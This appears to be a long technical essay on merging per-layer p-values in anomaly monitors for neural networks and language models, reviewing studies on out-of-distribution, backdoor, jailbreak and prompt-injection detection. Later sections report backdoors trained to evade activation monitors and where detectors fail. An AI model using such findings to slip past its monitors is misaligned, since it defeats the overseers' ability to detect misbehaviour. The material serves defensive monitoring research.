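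Vovk and colleagues also prove that no rule can give a result below the Simes value if the rule treats all layers alike, never gives a smaller result when a p-value rises, and is valid under any dependence. To see why, choose a small number a. Suppose that with probability Ka the p-values of a normal input are a, 2a, …, Ka in random order, and that otherwise they are all 1. Each layer's p-value is then valid, since it is at most ja with probability ja. A rule that treats layers alike gives the same result for every order, so that result occurs with probability at least Ka. A valid result therefore cannot be below Ka, which is the Simes value of these numbers. Any other set with the same Simes value has p-values at least as large when both sets are sorted, so its merged value cannot be lower.

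Hommel's rule does not reach this limit. Vovk and colleagues improve on it with the grid harmonic rule, which never gives a larger p-value and sometimes gives a smaller one.

### Fisher's rule counts the same evidence repeatedly

Fisher's rule multiplies the p-values together. If they are independent and uniform, the statistic

F = −2 (ln p₁ + … + ln p_K)

follows a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom, and the merged p-value is the probability that this distribution exceeds the observed F. Several moderately small p-values can therefore add up to strong evidence, as they should if the layers provide separate information.

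Fisher's method gives too many false alarms when the layers are identical. If ten layers all give the same p-value p, the statistic is −20 ln p. The 5% cutoff for 20 degrees of freedom is 31.41, which the statistic reaches when p ≤ e^(−31.41/20) = 0.208. The monitor therefore flags 20.8% of normal inputs instead of the nominal 5%. Adding more identical layers raises this rate to 27.1% with 32 layers, and it approaches 1/e, or 36.8%, as the number grows.

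With ten layers, a different dependence structure could raise the false-alarm rate to 56.5%, which is higher than the rate for identical layers. For 50 p-values at a nominal 1%, the results of Chen and colleagues imply a worst case of about 70%.

A flag from Fisher's rule is also hard to interpret. Vovk and colleagues note that a test assuming independence tests two claims at once, the null hypothesis and the independence of the p-values. A small merged p-value may mean that the input is anomalous or only that the layers are correlated, as layers sharing a residual stream are. The p-values from one input are not enough to determine which.

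### Averages and their correction factors

An operator could instead average the p-values, but an average of valid p-values need not be valid. For example, suppose U is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and two layers have p-values U and 2α − U when U is at most 2α, and both have p-value U otherwise. Each p-value is uniform on its own, but their average is exactly α whenever U ≤ 2α, so flagging when the average is at most α gives a false-alarm rate of 2α.

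Doubling the arithmetic mean corrects this for any number of layers and any dependence, a result that Vovk and Wang (2019), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, credit to Rüschendorf. They collect the factors for a whole family of averages:

- the arithmetic mean needs a factor of 2;
- the geometric mean needs a factor of e, about 2.72, although slightly less suffices for very few layers;
- the harmonic mean, K divided by the sum of the reciprocals 1/pₖ, needs a factor that grows with K.

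The geometric mean rule uses the same product of p-values as Fisher's rule, but with a threshold that allows for any dependence. With ten layers, Fisher's rule flags when the geometric mean is at most 0.208, which gives the worst case of 56.5% above, since e × 0.208 = 0.565.

For the harmonic mean and K of at least 3, the exact factor is

a = (y + K)² / ((y + 1)K), where y > 0 solves y² = K((y + 1) ln(y + 1) − y).

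This gives a = 2.75 for three layers, 3.56 for five and 6.07 for 32. The ratio of a to ln K approaches 1 as K grows, but slowly, and is still 1.51 at K = 400. Vovk and Wang tabulate this ratio rather than a itself, so their entry of 2.499 for K = 3 has to be multiplied by ln 3 = 1.099 to give 2.75. An operator can also use the simpler formula e ln K, which is always large enough for K above 2.

Some analysts use the harmonic mean without a correction factor, reasoning that it is nearly valid at small levels. *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this produces too many false alarms at every level, even when the p-values are independent. The harmonic mean is never larger than the Simes value, which is exactly uniform for independent uniform p-values, so the harmonic mean falls below any given threshold too often. The paper also shows that no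 constant factor is enough for every number of p-values K, even under independence.

### The Cauchy combination

The Cauchy combination has become popular because it needs no correction factor and appears to tolerate dependence. Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, convert each p-value into tan((0.5 − pₖ)π), average the results to get T, and report

p = 1/2 − arctan(T)/π.

For a uniform p-value, the converted number follows the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The average of K independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as a single one, and so does the average of K identical copies. The rule is therefore exact both for independent layers and for identical ones, the case in which Fisher's rule gave 20.8%.

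Between these extremes the guarantee is weaker. Liu and Xie assume that the scores behind each pair of p-values are jointly normal, and prove that the false-alarm rate divided by α tends to 1 as α tends to 0. This holds because a small p-value contributes about 1/(πp) to the average, so a single very small one dominates and the correlations among the rest hardly matter. For the same reason, the rule is nearly the same as the harmonic mean when some p-value is tiny. But the theorem does not bound the false-alarm rate at α = 5%, or at any other level an operator would choose.

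*Fixed-level calibration of the Cauchy combination test* (Ota, 2026) studies the test's false-alarm rate at a fixed level α when K normally distributed scores share one common factor, so that every pair has the same correlation ρ. As K grows, the rate approaches α only if ρ(ln K)³ tends to zero. If ρ is small but fixed, the rate can approach 50% as K grows.

The effect is mild for a few weakly correlated scores. With 32 scores and ρ = 0.1, Ota's approximation gives a false-alarm rate of roughly 5.2% instead of the nominal 5%. Layers are probably much more strongly correlated, and a monitor on thousands of features has a much larger K, so we can't rely on this figure in either case. Ota proposes a higher cutoff that corrects most of the error, but calculating it requires knowing ρ. *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (2024) gives a synthetic example in which the uncorrected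 rule fails to control its false-alarm rate.

Large conformal p-values also cause a problem. A p-value above 0.5 contributes a negative number, so a layer with p = 0.996 exactly cancels one with p = 0.004. *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* (2023) reports that this makes the rule conservative when p-values are negatively correlated, and that cutting off the negative tail fixes this.

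A conformal p-value can also equal exactly 1, when no calibration score is lower than the new one. The Cauchy rule then converts it to minus infinity, which no evidence from the other layers can outweigh. This is normal for sparse autoencoder features, because a feature that is zero gets a p-value of 1. An untruncated Cauchy rule over such features would hardly ever flag anything.

### Sparse and dense evidence

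Suppose five layers give the p-values 0.004, 0.02, 0.03, 0.30 and 0.60. The table shows the merged p-value under each rule for this example and for two simpler cases. These are a sparse case, where one layer reacts strongly and the other four do not react, and a dense case, where all five react slightly.

| Rule | Valid under | 0.004, 0.02, 0.03, 0.30, 0.60 | Sparse: 0.001 and four of 0.5 | Dense: five of 0.04 |
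|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | any dependence | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.200 |
| Simes | independence, some positive dependence | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.040 |
| Hommel | any dependence | 0.046 | 0.011 | 0.091 |
| Fisher | independence | 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.0004 |
| Cauchy | approximately, for small α and normal scores | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.040 |
| Harmonic mean × 3.56 | any dependence | 0.053 | 0.018 | 0.143 |
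| Geometric mean × e | any dependence | 0.145 | 0.392 | 0.109 |
| Arithmetic mean × 2 | any dependence | 0.382 | 0.800 | 0.080 |

At α = 5%, Bonferroni and Hommel flag the original five p-values, and the harmonic mean narrowly fails to. Bonferroni's 0.020 comes from the first layer alone and would be the same if the other four p-values were all 1. It equals the Simes value, so no rule that treats the layers alike and holds under any dependence could give a smaller merged p-value on this input.

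The arithmetic mean gives 0.382 because the two large p-values dominate it. One p-value of 0.60 among five adds 0.24 to the doubled mean, so the monitor cannot flag the input at 5% however small the other four are. The arithmetic mean can flag an input only when every layer's p-value is fairly small, while Bonferroni can flag it when a single layer's p-value is very small. The geometric and harmonic means fall between these two, with the harmonic mean closer to Bonferroni.

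In the dense case, not knowing how the layers depend on each other makes the input harder to flag. If the five layers were independent, their p-values of 0.04 would be strong evidence, and Fisher's rule would give 0.0004. But layers that are copies of one another provide only as much evidence as a single p-value of 0.04. A rule that holds under any dependence has to allow for copied layers, and none of those in the table flags the input at 5%, though the arithmetic mean comes closest.

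An operator who does not know what kind of anomaly to expect has some reason to prepare for sparse evidence. In the image experiments by Magesh and colleagues, layer 4 detected the house-number images that layers 2, 3 and 5 largely missed. A rule that required the layers to agree would have discarded that signal. An anomaly that enters at an early layer and persists through the residual stream would be closer to the dense case.

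Vovk and Wang found the same division in simulations. They shifted each of 50 or 400 normally distributed test statistics by three standard deviations, so every test carried evidence. When the correlation between pairs was 0.01 or 0.25, Bonferroni worked well and improved with more tests. At a correlation of 0.81, the geometric and arithmetic means did well, while Bonferroni got worse with more tests. As a rule of thumb, they suggest avoiding Bonferroni if the dependence may be substantial, using the harmonic mean as the safer choice, and using the geometric or arithmetic mean only if the dependence is certainly very strong.

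The operator must choose the rule before seeing the p-values. Running several rules and reporting the smallest result breaks the guarantee, because it is another form of multiple testing. But an operator can run two valid rules, take the smaller result and double it, which is Bonferroni applied to the two merged p-values. Combining Bonferroni and the geometric mean this way gives 0.040 for the original five p-values and 0.010 for the sparse case. Vovk and Wang found that this combination was often only slightly worse than the better of the two rules.

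### A trial on two medical language models

*Polysemantic Dropout* applies four of these rules to the layers of language models to detect questions outside a model's specialty. It uses two medical models built on Llama 2, EYE-LLaMA for eye medicine and MentaLLaMA for mental health.

The anomaly score is based on how much of a layer can be switched off before the model's answer changes in meaning. The procedure records the model's normal answer and lists the 30 neurons in the layer that were most active on its last token. It then switches off five of these neurons, has the model answer again, and asks a second language model whether the meaning has changed. It repeats this with five more neurons at a time until the meaning changes or all 30 are off. The dropout tolerance is the fraction of the layer's neurons that were off when the answer changed, and the score is 1 minus this tolerance. The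 paper predicts higher tolerance for familiar questions, on the hypothesis that the model encodes familiar material more redundantly.

They calculated a conformal p-value at each of layers 7, 15 and 22, chosen to represent early, middle and late processing, and merged the three. The foreign questions came from CovidQA, which draws on research articles about COVID-19, and MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions. When testing EYE-LLaMA, they removed the eye-medicine questions from MedMCQA. The results below are AUROC values, which give the chance that a random foreign question looks more unusual than a random in-domain one.

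| Method | CovidQA, EYE-LLaMA | CovidQA, MentaLLaMA | MedMCQA, EYE-LLaMA | MedMCQA, MentaLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, raw score | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Layer 7, p-value | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Layer 15, p-value | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Layer 22, p-value | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Majority vote of three layers | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Bonferroni | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
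| Harmonic mean | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Geometric mean | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The arithmetic mean did best or tied for best in every column. It improved on layer 7 alone by 0.06 to 0.08 for EYE-LLaMA and by 0.02 for MentaLLaMA. Bonferroni did worse than layer 7 alone on EYE-LLaMA, which suggests that the evidence was spread across many layers.

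The table's two AUROC values for layer 7, 0.53 and 0.77, should be nearly equal. A layer's p-value never increases as its score rises, so ranking questions by p-value should give the same order as ranking them by raw score, apart from ties. Calibration therefore cannot produce a gain of that size, and the two rows must differ in some other way, perhaps in how they treat questions that have no score.

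The score may also depend as much on a question's format as on its subject. About 41% of the eye questions whose answers changed within the first ten neurons were multiple-choice, compared with 10% of those whose answers changed only after more than 30. MedMCQA consists entirely of multiple-choice questions.

### What the trial says about false alarms

AUROC cannot test the false-alarm guarantee. Multiplying every merged p-value by the same constant doesn't change the order of the questions, so the arithmetic mean has the same AUROC with or without its factor of 2. The table therefore compares the averages but can't show whether their correction factors are right.

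*Polysemantic Dropout* uses the wrong factor for the harmonic mean. It uses ln K, which is 1.10 for three layers, but the exact factor is 2.75. Vovk and Wang list ln K only as the limit for large K, and they note that it does not give a valid rule for finite K. Under the worst dependence, a three-layer harmonic-mean monitor with this factor and a nominal rate of 5% would flag 12.5% of normal inputs. The rate would be lower for layers that mostly agree, and it would be 4.6% for three identical layers. The main results in *Polysemantic Dropout* use the arithmetic mean, whose stated factor of 2 is correct.

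The paper also reports false-alarm rates measured directly, at thresholds from 0 to 50% in steps of 5 points. The in-domain questions were split at random into 20% for calibration and 80% for testing, and the results were averaged over five such splits. The rate stayed below the threshold everywhere for EYE-LLaMA, but for MentaLLaMA it exceeded the threshold in some cases at the upper end of the range.

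The paper suggests that the calibration data may not have represented the training distribution well enough. But the test and calibration questions came from the same random split, so they were exchangeable whether or not they resembled the training data. Chance is not a convincing explanation either, since the reported standard deviations between splits are typically about 0.001.

A missing factor of 2 is one possible cause. The text doubles the average p-value, but the printed algorithm compares the undoubled average with the threshold. With doubling, a threshold of 50% would flag 25% of normal inputs if the three layers were identical and 7% if they were independent. Without it, the rate would be 50% in both cases, so a result slightly above 50% would not be surprising.

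High thresholds also matter little in practice, and the score may not work at low ones. An answer can change after 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 neurons, so each layer has at most six different scores and many p-values are tied. The smallest p-value a layer can give is roughly the share of scored calibration questions whose answers change after the first five neurons. At layer 15, in a sample of eye questions, 59% of answers changed within ten neurons and 78% within 30. Unless very few of those answers changed within the first five neurons, no question could get a p-value as low as 5% at that layer. A high AUROC does not rule this out, because AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates.

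### Layers without a p-value

Some answers don't change even when all 30 neurons are dropped, which leaves the score and the p-value at that layer undefined. On EYE-LLaMA's calibration questions, the answer changed for 91% at layer 7, 74% at layer 15 and 56% at layer 22. *Polysemantic Dropout* merges whichever p-values exist and treats the question as normal if there are none. EYE-LLaMA had no p-values for 3% of its questions.

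Omitting layers without a score can cause false alarms, unlike passing the question. Suppose each layer's calibration also leaves out questions that have no score there. Each p-value is then valid among the remaining questions, but the merging theorem assumes a fixed set of layers, and here the set depends on the question. If each layer gave a p-value of 2.5% or less only when the other two had none, the doubled mean for those questions would be at most 5%. Across the three layers, the monitor would flag about 7% of normal questions instead of the nominal 5%.

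This pattern is unlikely, because a question that is fragile at one layer is probably fragile at the others too. But the guarantee was supposed to hold without such assumptions.

A simple repair is to give the lowest anomaly score to any answer that survives all 30 neurons, both in calibration and for new questions, because this is the most robust result the procedure can record. A surviving answer gets a p-value of 1. Every question then has a score at every layer, the rank argument applies to each p-value, and the number of layers is always three.

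The repair would change which rule is best. With three layers, a single p-value of 1 makes the doubled arithmetic mean at least 0.67, so a monitor using that rule could never flag a question whose answer survived at even one layer. At layer 22, the answer survived for 44% of EYE-LLaMA's calibration questions. With Bonferroni or the harmonic mean, the monitor could still flag such questions based on the other two layers.

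## Can the layer scores be combined first and calibrated once?

An operator with calibration inputs can combine the raw layer scores into one number and calibrate only that number, instead of calibrating every layer and merging the p-values. Bonferroni and the other merging rules that hold under any dependence have to allow for the worst possible dependence between layers, but the operator can use the calibration inputs to observe how the layers are actually related.

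Let s₁, …, s_K be the scores that K detectors give one input, and let g be any fixed function of them, such as their average or their maximum. Then

T = g(s₁, …, s_K)

is itself an anomaly score, because the network, the detectors and g together form one fixed function that takes an input and returns a number. The operator computes T for the calibration inputs and gives the new input a conformal p-value from its rank among them.

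The rank argument applies to T as it does to any other score, so this p-value is valid however the layers are related, even if they are copies of one another or move in opposite directions. The calibration inputs have the same dependence between layers, so the distribution of T already reflects it.

With ten identical layers and a nominal rate of 5%, Fisher's rule with its textbook cutoff of 31.41 flags 20.8% of normal inputs. On a large calibration set, Fisher's statistic would exceed 59.9 for 5% of normal inputs, so an operator would use 59.9 as the cutoff instead. Similarly, an operator using *Polysemantic Dropout* could rank the plain average of the layer p-values among the averages for held-out questions, and would then not need the factor of 2.

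The amount of calibration data no longer grows with the number of layers. A test at 1% needs 99 calibration inputs however many detectors T combines, while Bonferroni needs 3,199 for 32 layers. To be 95% confident that the threshold in use meets the 1% limit, the operator needs 299 inputs instead of Bonferroni's 20,674. If g rescales the layers or corrects for their correlations, the operator needs more normal inputs, beyond those used for calibration, to estimate the scales or correlations.

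### What the operator gives up

The operator has to fix g in advance, and a poor choice can make the monitor nearly useless against some anomalies. Suppose 32 layers have normally distributed scores with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, and an anomaly raises one layer's score by 5. The average score rises by only 0.16, and its standard deviation is 0.72. A monitor that calibrates the average at 1% catches 1.7% of these anomalies, while Bonferroni catches 94%. Calibrating the largest score would do at least as well as Bonferroni given enough calibration data, because its threshold would reflect the actual correlation. But the largest score is a poor choice when every layer shifts a little.

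Operators can learn g from examples of anomalies. Haroush and colleagues describe earlier image detectors that took a weighted average of the layers' Mahalanobis scores, with weights fitted to a small sample of foreign images. The false-alarm guarantee still holds as long as the calibration set isn't used in the fitting, but the monitor may become worse at catching anomalies unlike those in the sample.

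Converting each layer's score to a rank before combining can discard too much information. With 99 reference inputs and 32 independent layers, a normal input has a 27.5% chance of outranking all 99 in at least one layer. These inputs would all share the smallest possible minimum p-value, so a monitor that calibrated this minimum could never flag anything at the 1% level. Haroush and colleagues point out the same problem for layers with many channels. Raw scores on a common scale avoid it because they preserve how far an input's score exceeds the reference scores.

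An alarm from T also rejects only the global null, so it doesn't show which layers are anomalous. The operator can look up which layers contributed most to T, but that ranking has no error guarantee. Bonferroni identifies the layers whose tests rejected, and the probability of wrongly flagging any layer is at most α.

Finally, replacing one detector changes T for every calibration input, so the operator must recalibrate. This takes little compute if the operator has stored the other layers' scores, because only the new detector has to run. Under Bonferroni, the other layers' thresholds would not change.

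### From channel to layer to network

Haroush and colleagues built an early detector of this kind for image classifiers in 2021 and called it Max-Simes-Fisher. In these networks each channel produces a grid of numbers, one for each place in the picture. To test whether a picture fits a given class, say cats, the detector goes through four steps:

1. For each channel, it takes the largest number in the grid and finds where that number ranks among those from training pictures of cats. Unusually low values count as evidence as well as unusually high ones.
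2. For each layer, it merges the channels' p-values with the Simes formula.
3. For the whole network, it combines the layers' values with Fisher's formula, which gives one total.
4. It ranks this total among the totals of held-out pictures of cats.

The "Max" in the name refers to the largest number in each grid, not to the largest p-value over classes.

The first three steps only define g, so neither Simes nor Fisher has to be valid. The channel p-values can even come from the network's own training pictures, because only the final ranking needs fresh data. The printed algorithm takes the smaller of two one-sided p-values without doubling it, but this does no harm because it changes every picture's total by the same constant and leaves the ranking unchanged.

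Suppose a layer has four channels with p-values 0.004, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The Simes value is 4 × 0.004 = 0.016. If two other layers have Simes values of 0.10 and 0.40, Fisher's total is −2 (ln 0.016 + ln 0.10 + ln 0.40) = 14.7. Fisher's formula, which assumes independent layers, gives a p-value of 0.023. If 40 of 999 held-out cats have a total of 14.7 or more, the calibrated p-value is 41/1,000, or 0.041.

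Haroush and colleagues compared eight versions of this design. They used two kinds of network, DenseNet and ResNet, each trained on three collections of images and tested on three foreign collections, for a total of 18 combinations. The table gives the average percentage of foreign images caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Across channels | Across layers | Largest value in each grid | Average value in each grid |
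|---|---|---|---|
| Simes | Fisher | 96.4 | 91.1 |
| Fisher | Fisher | 95.3 | 89.8 |
| Simes | Simes | 95.3 | 87.9 |
| Fisher | Simes | 90.1 | 80.1 |

Fisher's advantage across layers suggests that an anomaly tends to show up in many layers. Simes's advantage across channels could mean that only a few channels carry the evidence, or that the channels are so strongly correlated that adding them up gains little. In a further experiment, a random tenth of the channels still caught 95.2% of foreign images. This would be unlikely if only a few channels carried the evidence, so the result favours the correlation explanation.

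The best version that read a single layer caught only 64.7%. This suggests that a monitor does poorly if it reads only the end of the network. It doesn't show that combining layers beats the best single layer in the whole network, because Haroush and colleagues tried single layers only near the end. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) similarly reports that the last layer was rarely the best in text models, and proposes combining scores from every layer without labelled anomalies.

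Using more layers did not always help. A baseline that used only the classifier's confidence did better than Max-Simes-Fisher when the foreign images closely resembled the training images, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two related collections of small photographs. Early layers respond to edges and textures that both collections share, so they mostly add noise. Giving the final layer more weight improved these results.

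### Does the 96.4% come with a guarantee?

To match earlier work, Haroush and colleagues estimated every distribution in the benchmark from the network's training images, including the one for the final ranking. They note that this violates the guarantee, because the network has already adapted to those images. They then set the threshold so that exactly 5% of normal test images exceeded it. The 96.4% is therefore a fair measure of detection at an observed 5% false-alarm rate, but it does not show whether calibration would have achieved that rate.

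They tested the guarantee separately on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house-number images. For each class they used 800 held-out images for the final ranking and 200 others to check the p-values, which followed the uniform distribution as the theory predicts. Detection averaged 98.1% over 12 pairings, the same as the benchmark version on those pairings. They left out CIFAR-100 because its classes have too few held-out images. It was also the training set on which the detector had performed worst with one of the two networks. Each class needs its own calibration set, so the amount of calibration data needed here grows with the number of classes but not with the number of layers.

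### When the layers repeat each other

Calibration controls the false-alarm rate even when layers are correlated, but the correlation can still reduce power. In a DenseNet each layer receives the outputs of earlier layers directly, and Haroush and colleagues found that even distant layers gave correlated p-values. In the ResNet the correlations faded quickly with distance. They suggest that the DenseNet correlations are why their detector did less well on that network. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and house numbers as the anomaly, it caught 83.7% of anomalies on DenseNet, compared with 89.3% for a rival method. On ResNet it caught 89.7%, compared with the rival's 80.8%.

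Correlation between layers makes anomalies harder to detect. For a normal input, each layer contributes a term −2 ln p with mean 2 and variance 4. With K layers and a correlation r between every pair of terms, the total has mean 2K and variance 4K(1 + (K − 1)r). For 32 layers, the mean is 64 regardless of r, but the standard deviation is 11 if the terms are independent and 46 if r is 0.5. Calibration on correlated terms therefore gives a higher threshold, and an anomaly has to raise the total much further to be caught.

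Haroush and colleagues sorted the layers into groups with little correlation inside each, then used Fisher's method within groups and Simes' method between them, but the gain was marginal. Another option is to estimate the correlations and build them into g.

### Language models and Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

Min and colleagues take this second route in their monitor for language models, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting. It reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. For each layer ℓ it takes the change δ from that layer's input to its output and computes

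s_ℓ = ‖(δ − μ) / σ‖,

where μ and σ hold the mean and standard deviation of each component of δ over 200 normal examples. It then puts the layer scores on a common scale by subtracting each layer's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. The result is a list z with one entry per layer, and the final score is

D = √[(z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄)],

where z̄ is the average of z and P is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the layer scores.

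This is the Mahalanobis distance again, computed on layer scores instead of activations. If the scores of several correlated layers rise together, D counts them as partly the same evidence. D can also detect when two scores that normally rise and fall together move apart, which tests of one layer at a time miss.

For 32 layers, the covariance matrix has 528 distinct entries, and 200 examples give only a noisy estimate of them. Inverting the matrix magnifies the noise, so Min and colleagues use Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a simpler one that has no correlations, in a proportion calculated from the data.

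Their main test used backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They combined seven types of trigger with two kinds of misbehaviour to make 14 backdoored versions of each of four models, 56 in total. They compared D with a monitor that reads only the third layer from the end. The table shows percentages averaged over each model's 14 versions. A "miss" is a triggered prompt on which the backdoor still worked.

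| Model | Misses, one layer | Misses, all layers | False alarms, one layer | False alarms, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.7 | 9.4 | 12.1 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2 | 0.9 | 13.9 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2 | 6.8 | 10.7 | 15.6 |

Combining all the layers made a large difference on only one model and produced more false alarms on every model. Its main benefit is that the operator doesn't have to guess the right layer. For one backdoor on Qwen2.5-7B, the single layer missed 70% of triggered prompts and the combined score missed none. But for one backdoor on Llama-3-8B, the single layer missed 0.5% and the combined score missed 30%, because layers without any signal diluted the evidence.

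The combined score, D, was also harder to evade. Min and colleagues trained backdoors on Llama-3-8B with a penalty for raising D. With a moderate penalty, the single-layer monitor missed 97%, 98.5% and 35% of triggered prompts for three trigger types, while D missed 15.5%, 2% and none. With a stronger penalty, D missed 76.5% of triggered prompts for one type.

### Where in the network the anomalies appeared

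Min and colleagues also looked at each layer's score separately to see which depths carry the signal. Backdoors showed up mostly in the later part of the network, though the best layer varied. It was in the last third for 11 of the 14 backdoors on Gemma-2-9B, and in the middle third for seven on Llama-3-8B. Jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's safety training, stood out most in the first few layers when they contained gibberish suffixes or told the model to ignore all rules. Scores for milder role-play prompts peaked slightly deeper.

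A third group of attacks was prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model has been asked to process, such as an email. Min and colleagues place the signal for these attacks in the middle layers, but their results are mixed. When the instructions were hidden in a programming question, the strongest signal came from late layers in three of the four models. They describe the pattern of early, middle and late bands as preliminary, and it is best treated that way.

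### Why did a 10% target give 15% false alarms?

Min and colleagues set their threshold to flag 10% of normal prompts. On average, it flagged 12.5%, 14.8%, 15.2% and 15.7% for the four models. These averages leave out one faulty backdoored version each of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They attribute the excess to "finite-sample variance" with 200 calibration examples.

Chance variation should put the rate below 10% about as often as above it. With 200 calibration prompts and about 200 test prompts, the measured rate should have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Of the 56 backdoored versions, 53 had rates above 10%, one had exactly 10%, and two were below. The 56 results are not independent, and if they shared calibration and test prompts, one unlucky sample of prompts could have raised many of the rates.

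The excess false alarms in the prompt-injection tests are harder to explain by luck. Min and colleagues took 100 normal emails and 100 normal programming questions. For each group, they calibrated on 80 and tested on the other 20, rotating until they had tested all 100. With a fixed score, this procedure leaves little to chance, because an unusual email that adds a false alarm when it is tested also raises the threshold when it is used for calibration. The false-alarm rate should have been close to 10 or 11%, but it was between 13% and 19% in all eight combinations of model and material. A difference between calibration and deployment traffic cannot explain this either, since the calibration and test examples came from the same pool.

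Another possible explanation is how the method reuses its calibration examples. To set the threshold, it leaves out one example at a time, re-estimates the covariance matrix of the layer scores from the others, and scores the example it left out. As described, it does not re-estimate μ and σ, the means and standard deviations of the individual activation changes. For Llama-3-8B, these are 262,144 numbers estimated from 200 examples. Each calibration example therefore helps fit part of the detector that scores it, which tends to make the threshold too low and the false-alarm rate too high.

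We can estimate the size of this effect at one layer with normally distributed activations, 4,096 components and 200 calibration examples. A calibration example has an average squared distance of 4,096, and a new normal prompt has one about 2% larger, which makes the distances about 64.0 and 64.6. Extreme values widen the gap, because a calibration example can be at most about 14 standard deviations from a mean it helped to estimate, while a new prompt can be any distance away.

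Even a small bias in D can raise the false-alarm rate. If D² for normal prompts followed a chi-squared distribution with 32 degrees of freedom, the rate would rise from 10% to 15% if D were about 3% higher for new prompts than for calibration prompts. Whether the bias is this large depends on how much the layer distances vary among normal prompts. A shift of 0.6 matters if the distances typically vary by one unit, but hardly matters if they vary by ten.

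The means and standard deviations used to standardize each layer's scores also include the left-out example, but this should matter much less, because shifting or rescaling one layer's scores affects a Mahalanobis distance only slightly, through the shrinkage.

This explanation is an inference from the published procedure, and one result fits it poorly. The bias in squared distance should be about 5% with 80 calibration examples and 2% with 200, yet the false-alarm rates were about the same in the prompt-injection tests as in the backdoor tests. The two tests used different prompts, so the comparison is weak. Re-estimating μ and σ for each left-out example would show whether the explanation is correct.

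Even then, the method would not have an exact guarantee. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, call leave-one-out p-values "heuristic approximations". These p-values should be nearly right if leaving out one example barely changes the detector.

The operator could restore the guarantee by splitting the 200 examples, using 101 to estimate μ, σ, the layer averages and the covariance matrix, and the other 99 to calibrate D. Flagging any prompt whose D exceeds the tenth-largest calibration score then gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 10%, averaged over calibration sets, if there are no ties. The estimates used to compute D would be less precise, which could reduce power. The true false-alarm rate would also vary more between calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points instead of 2.1.

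### What combining cannot add

Johnston and colleagues tested anomaly detectors on "quirky" language models, which follow a faulty rule when a prompt contains certain names. Their results show how much combining layers helps when the individual layers are weak. They fitted the detectors to easy questions and tested them on harder ones. For each task, they report the average single-layer AUROC and the AUROC after combining the layers' scores. The table shows results for a Mahalanobis detector on Llama 3.1 8B and for the local outlier factor on Mistral 7B. The local outlier factor checks whether an input lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours do.

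| Task | Mistral, average layer | Mistral, combined | Llama, average layer | Llama, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.855 | 0.999 | 0.925 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.889 | 0.999 | 0.907 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.848 | 0.993 | 0.936 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.864 | 0.987 | 0.504 | 0.491 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.732 | 0.846 | 0.513 | 0.517 |
| Sentiment | 0.619 | 0.658 | 0.532 | 0.541 |
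| Logical inference | 0.522 | 0.513 | 0.525 | 0.532 |
| Science questions | 0.547 | 0.619 | 0.419 | 0.365 |

Combining layers made detection nearly perfect where single layers carried a clear signal, but didn't help where they were close to guessing. On Llama's science questions, single layers did worse than guessing, and combining them made the result even worse. The answer was "true" for nearly all the easy science questions and "false" for nearly all the hard ones, so the detector scored even normal test questions as unusual.

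Individual layers sometimes beat the combination. On Llama's population questions, layer 10 alone reached 0.621. For sentiment, a detector based on how much each part of the network influences the answer reached 0.809 at layer 31, and only 0.322 when combined across layers. But an operator without labelled anomalies could not have known to use layer 31.

Adding a different kind of detector did not help either. In earlier experiments on Mistral 7B, EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, averaged the Mahalanobis scores for activations with those for influence on the answer. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.843, compared with 0.871 for activations alone. A simple average gives the weaker detector as much weight as the stronger one.

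No detector worked on every task. On Llama, EleutherAI found that all of them did poorly on every task outside arithmetic, even though the model had clearly learned the faulty rules on several of these tasks. Success depended largely on how far apart the model's activations were for the two kinds of prompt. Johnston and colleagues measured this as the squared distance between the two groups' averages divided by the total variance, and no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01. No choice of g can recover a difference that the layer scores do not contain. EleutherAI concluded that a model could behave anomalously in ways that matter without these methods reliably detecting it, and gave the work lower priority.

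A later paper, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), looks for the missing signal outside the activations. Its method makes many small random changes to a model's weights and measures how closely the loss on a new input varies with the loss on trusted inputs. A weak correlation suggests that the model is processing the new input by a different mechanism. The paper reports AUROC values of at least 0.98 across several types of language-model backdoor, including some trained to evade activation monitors. The method also produces one score per input, so an operator could calibrate that score alone or include it in g alongside the layer scores.

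## Does the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure control errors over layers, features or inputs?

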